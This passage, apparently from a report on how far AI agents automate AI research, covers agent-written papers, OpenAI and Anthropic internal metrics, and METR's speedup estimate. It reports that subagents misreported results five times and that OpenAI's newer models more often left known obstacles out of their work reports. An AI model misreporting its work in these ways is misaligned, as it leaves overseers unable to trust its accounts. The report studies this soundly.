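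One was poor judgement about what a convincing study needs. The personas agent tested its method on a few hand-picked traits. Its own AI reviewer pointed out that these were "the friendliest possible case", but listed this among many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all about equal weight. The human grader thought the choice of traits was one of the paper's main faults.

The agents also lacked creativity in responding to criticism. On the tables project, ten rounds of AI review and revision all ended in a "weak reject". The agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of designing a stronger test of its idea or approaching the question differently. Africa noticed that the personas agent's hypotheses also "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

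Neither agent started over after pursuing a bad approach. The one on the tables project considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. It could easily have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

They also managed time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It left almost two thirds of its model budget unspent, and the other agent left 59%. The agents that tried to reproduce published papers in *RECLAIM* had the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much work fits into a day, and don't account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

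Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. An agent that runs for several days has to compress its earlier context to make room for new text, and it can lose rules it acknowledged on the first day.

Cheating was not a problem. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Both agents began with claims that would have made attractive papers, but dropped those claims when the evidence contradicted them.

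The AI reviewers never accepted a draft in the agents' internal reviews, and they found many of the faults that the human graders found. If models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgements as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing whether these reviewers can recognise good work would require giving them good papers too.

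### How much the rejections show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's problems. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It had used most of the money before it began to scale up a candidate solution. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

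Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't change the verdicts, since the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The setup may have mattered more, because the agents had to deliver a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. This may have pushed them toward weak negative results. A bug in OpenClaw also wiped part of the context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, though the run with fewer interruptions went wrong in the same ways.

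The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They published the reviews and the available logs so that others can check their interpretation. The models they used are no longer the strongest, and newer ones did much better on TasteVal, so they might also do better if the study were repeated.

The study is also limited as evidence about algorithmic progress because neither question was about training a model more efficiently, where the agent could have tracked the loss. AI as Normal Technology expects agents to bring rapid progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems faster and cheaper, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress overall. Much of the work on training methods has such a measure. The shadow evaluations are better evidence about the work that doesn't, such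 as deciding that a line of research has failed and finding a different one.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

Inside the laboratories, agents seldom have to run a project alone, because researchers give them parts of it and step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

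The intern still needed a good deal of supervision. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Open-ended work often has an unclear outcome, so these figures are probably weak evidence about it.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds the second and fourth figures here:

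| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The figure for environments may matter most for automating research. Automated searches work well when someone has built a reliable test, and agents are apparently still bad at building such tests.

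A success rate below 50% can still save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, the expected time is 1 + 6 × (1 − p) hours, where p is the success rate. At 13% this is 6.2 hours, slightly longer than doing the task alone. At 35% it is 4.9 hours. So over the summer, delegating these longer tasks may have gone from wasting a little time to saving a worthwhile amount.

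But the saving depends on quick checking. If each check takes two hours, the researcher saves only about six minutes at 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Newer models may make checking harder. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

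OpenAI warns that the rise in success rates may also come partly from researchers choosing different tasks. Imagine an agent that completes 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If four fifths of the tasks it receives are hard, it succeeds 24% of the time. If researchers learn what it is good at and make only half the tasks hard, it succeeds 45% of the time, although the agent is no better. The figures could also understate the improvement. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, and this would happen if they also chose harder tasks within each length.

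Some of the less formal evidence is harder to dismiss. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The unwritten knowledge that Owen's interviewees described in 2024 included how to handle problems with computing clusters. Agents with access to the company's systems evidently now deal with many of these problems.

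### What the agents are worth to researchers

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Infobae (2026) reports that the time agents spent working per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October. In one survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

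Another survey gives a rough idea of how much this adds to research output. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Suppose research output is A × K^γ × L^(1−γ), where K is compute, L is human labour, and A is the boost from agents. If each sacrifice would exactly cancel the boost, then

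A × 0.7^γ = 1 and A × 0.6^(1−γ) = 1

These give a γ of about 0.59 and an A of about 1.23, which would mean that agents raise output by around a quarter and that compute matters somewhat more than people. The 1.23 could be quite wrong, because the answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade and the formula assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. Still, it is far smaller than the growth in agents' working time would suggest.

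### Who had the ideas behind Astra

OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas in two of its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, and models had helped implement those ideas. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

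For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic's automated researchers found useful post-training methods in the same year. Agents may be able to find such methods when somebody sets up a search for them, but OpenAI may not have relied on such searches for these models.

The change in pretraining fits Pachocki's remark that AI had made design contributions to the latest models. But two or three recollections are weak evidence of a trend, and people are not very good at remembering who first had an idea in a long conversation. The researchers also gave no compute-equivalent gain for the ideas they shared with Codex, and a suggestion that rescues a method worth 1.5x matters much more than one that improves a method worth 1.02x.

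Even so, in the second researcher's story, a person had an idea that wasn't working, and the agent supplied the missing piece. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents gave up on promising ideas after a weak first test. A researcher who can judge well which ideas deserve persistence, working with an agent that can suggest dozens of repairs, may get further than either would alone.

OpenAI's staff mostly believe they are still better than the models at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that this would last. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale.

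In the September report, OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, and high-level planning made up a tiny share. This suggests that people still choose the direction of research, but the evidence is limited because a decision about what to work on may take one sentence, while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence.

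### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic measures the division of work more directly with its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

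Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. At AL5, an AI system would by itself notice a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method as risks. A model might rate AI-generated work too generously. It may also miss unrecorded supervision that happens in conversation, which would make Claude look more independent than it was.

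Rating errors alone can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, unless those errors changed a great deal in six months. It is less clear what the 26% is a percentage of. Suppose a project consists of 20 tasks, one of which is choosing the method. If Claude leads the other 19, it leads 95% of the tasks, but the project's success may still depend mostly on the choice of method, which a person made.

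The company's figures for code have the same weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) and The Decoder report on the same essay from Anthropic, but The Decoder puts the share above 90%. Either way, people have to review the code before the company uses it, and they now can't keep up. Until they can, a model that writes code faster will mainly add to the code waiting for review.

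### From activity to algorithmic progress

None of these numbers measures algorithmic progress. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. A laboratory could double both its experiments and the code it writes without reducing the computation needed to reach a given loss.

Scores of the finished models come closer to measuring progress. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, progress at the frontier has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, so at face value progress is 17% faster. But OpenAI's models score higher on its own version than on the original, so there may have been no acceleration. Capability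 also depends on computation and data, so even a real acceleration might not come from better methods.

Outsiders with access to a laboratory could make such figures more trustworthy. METR has looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger of agents operating outside their developers' control, not the speed of research. The assessment also ended in mid-March, before most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI.

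METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying a question much closer to this report's. Infobae, citing the news site The Defiant, reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. If so, the use of AI would by itself have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

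This is the strongest evidence so far from outside Anthropic that AI is speeding up the improvement of frontier models. If better methods had previously given a 3x gain each year and the whole speedup applied to them, they would now give 3^1.9, or about 8x. This is an upper estimate because some of the speedup may have come from extra computation, better data or faster engineering. The 80% must also be less certain than the overall rate, since METR had to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

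A laboratory willing to use the compute could measure agents' contribution to algorithmic progress more directly. It would train models with its January methods and with its October methods and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same loss. Suppose the January methods need 10^22 FLOP and the October methods need 4 × 10^21, a gain of 2.5x. The laboratory would then remove the changes that agents had proposed from the October methods and train again. If the remaining methods need 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the agents' proposals account for a gain of 1.25x. The laboratory could publish these ratios without revealing its methods, but they would not include the effect of agents helping to carry out human ideas sooner.
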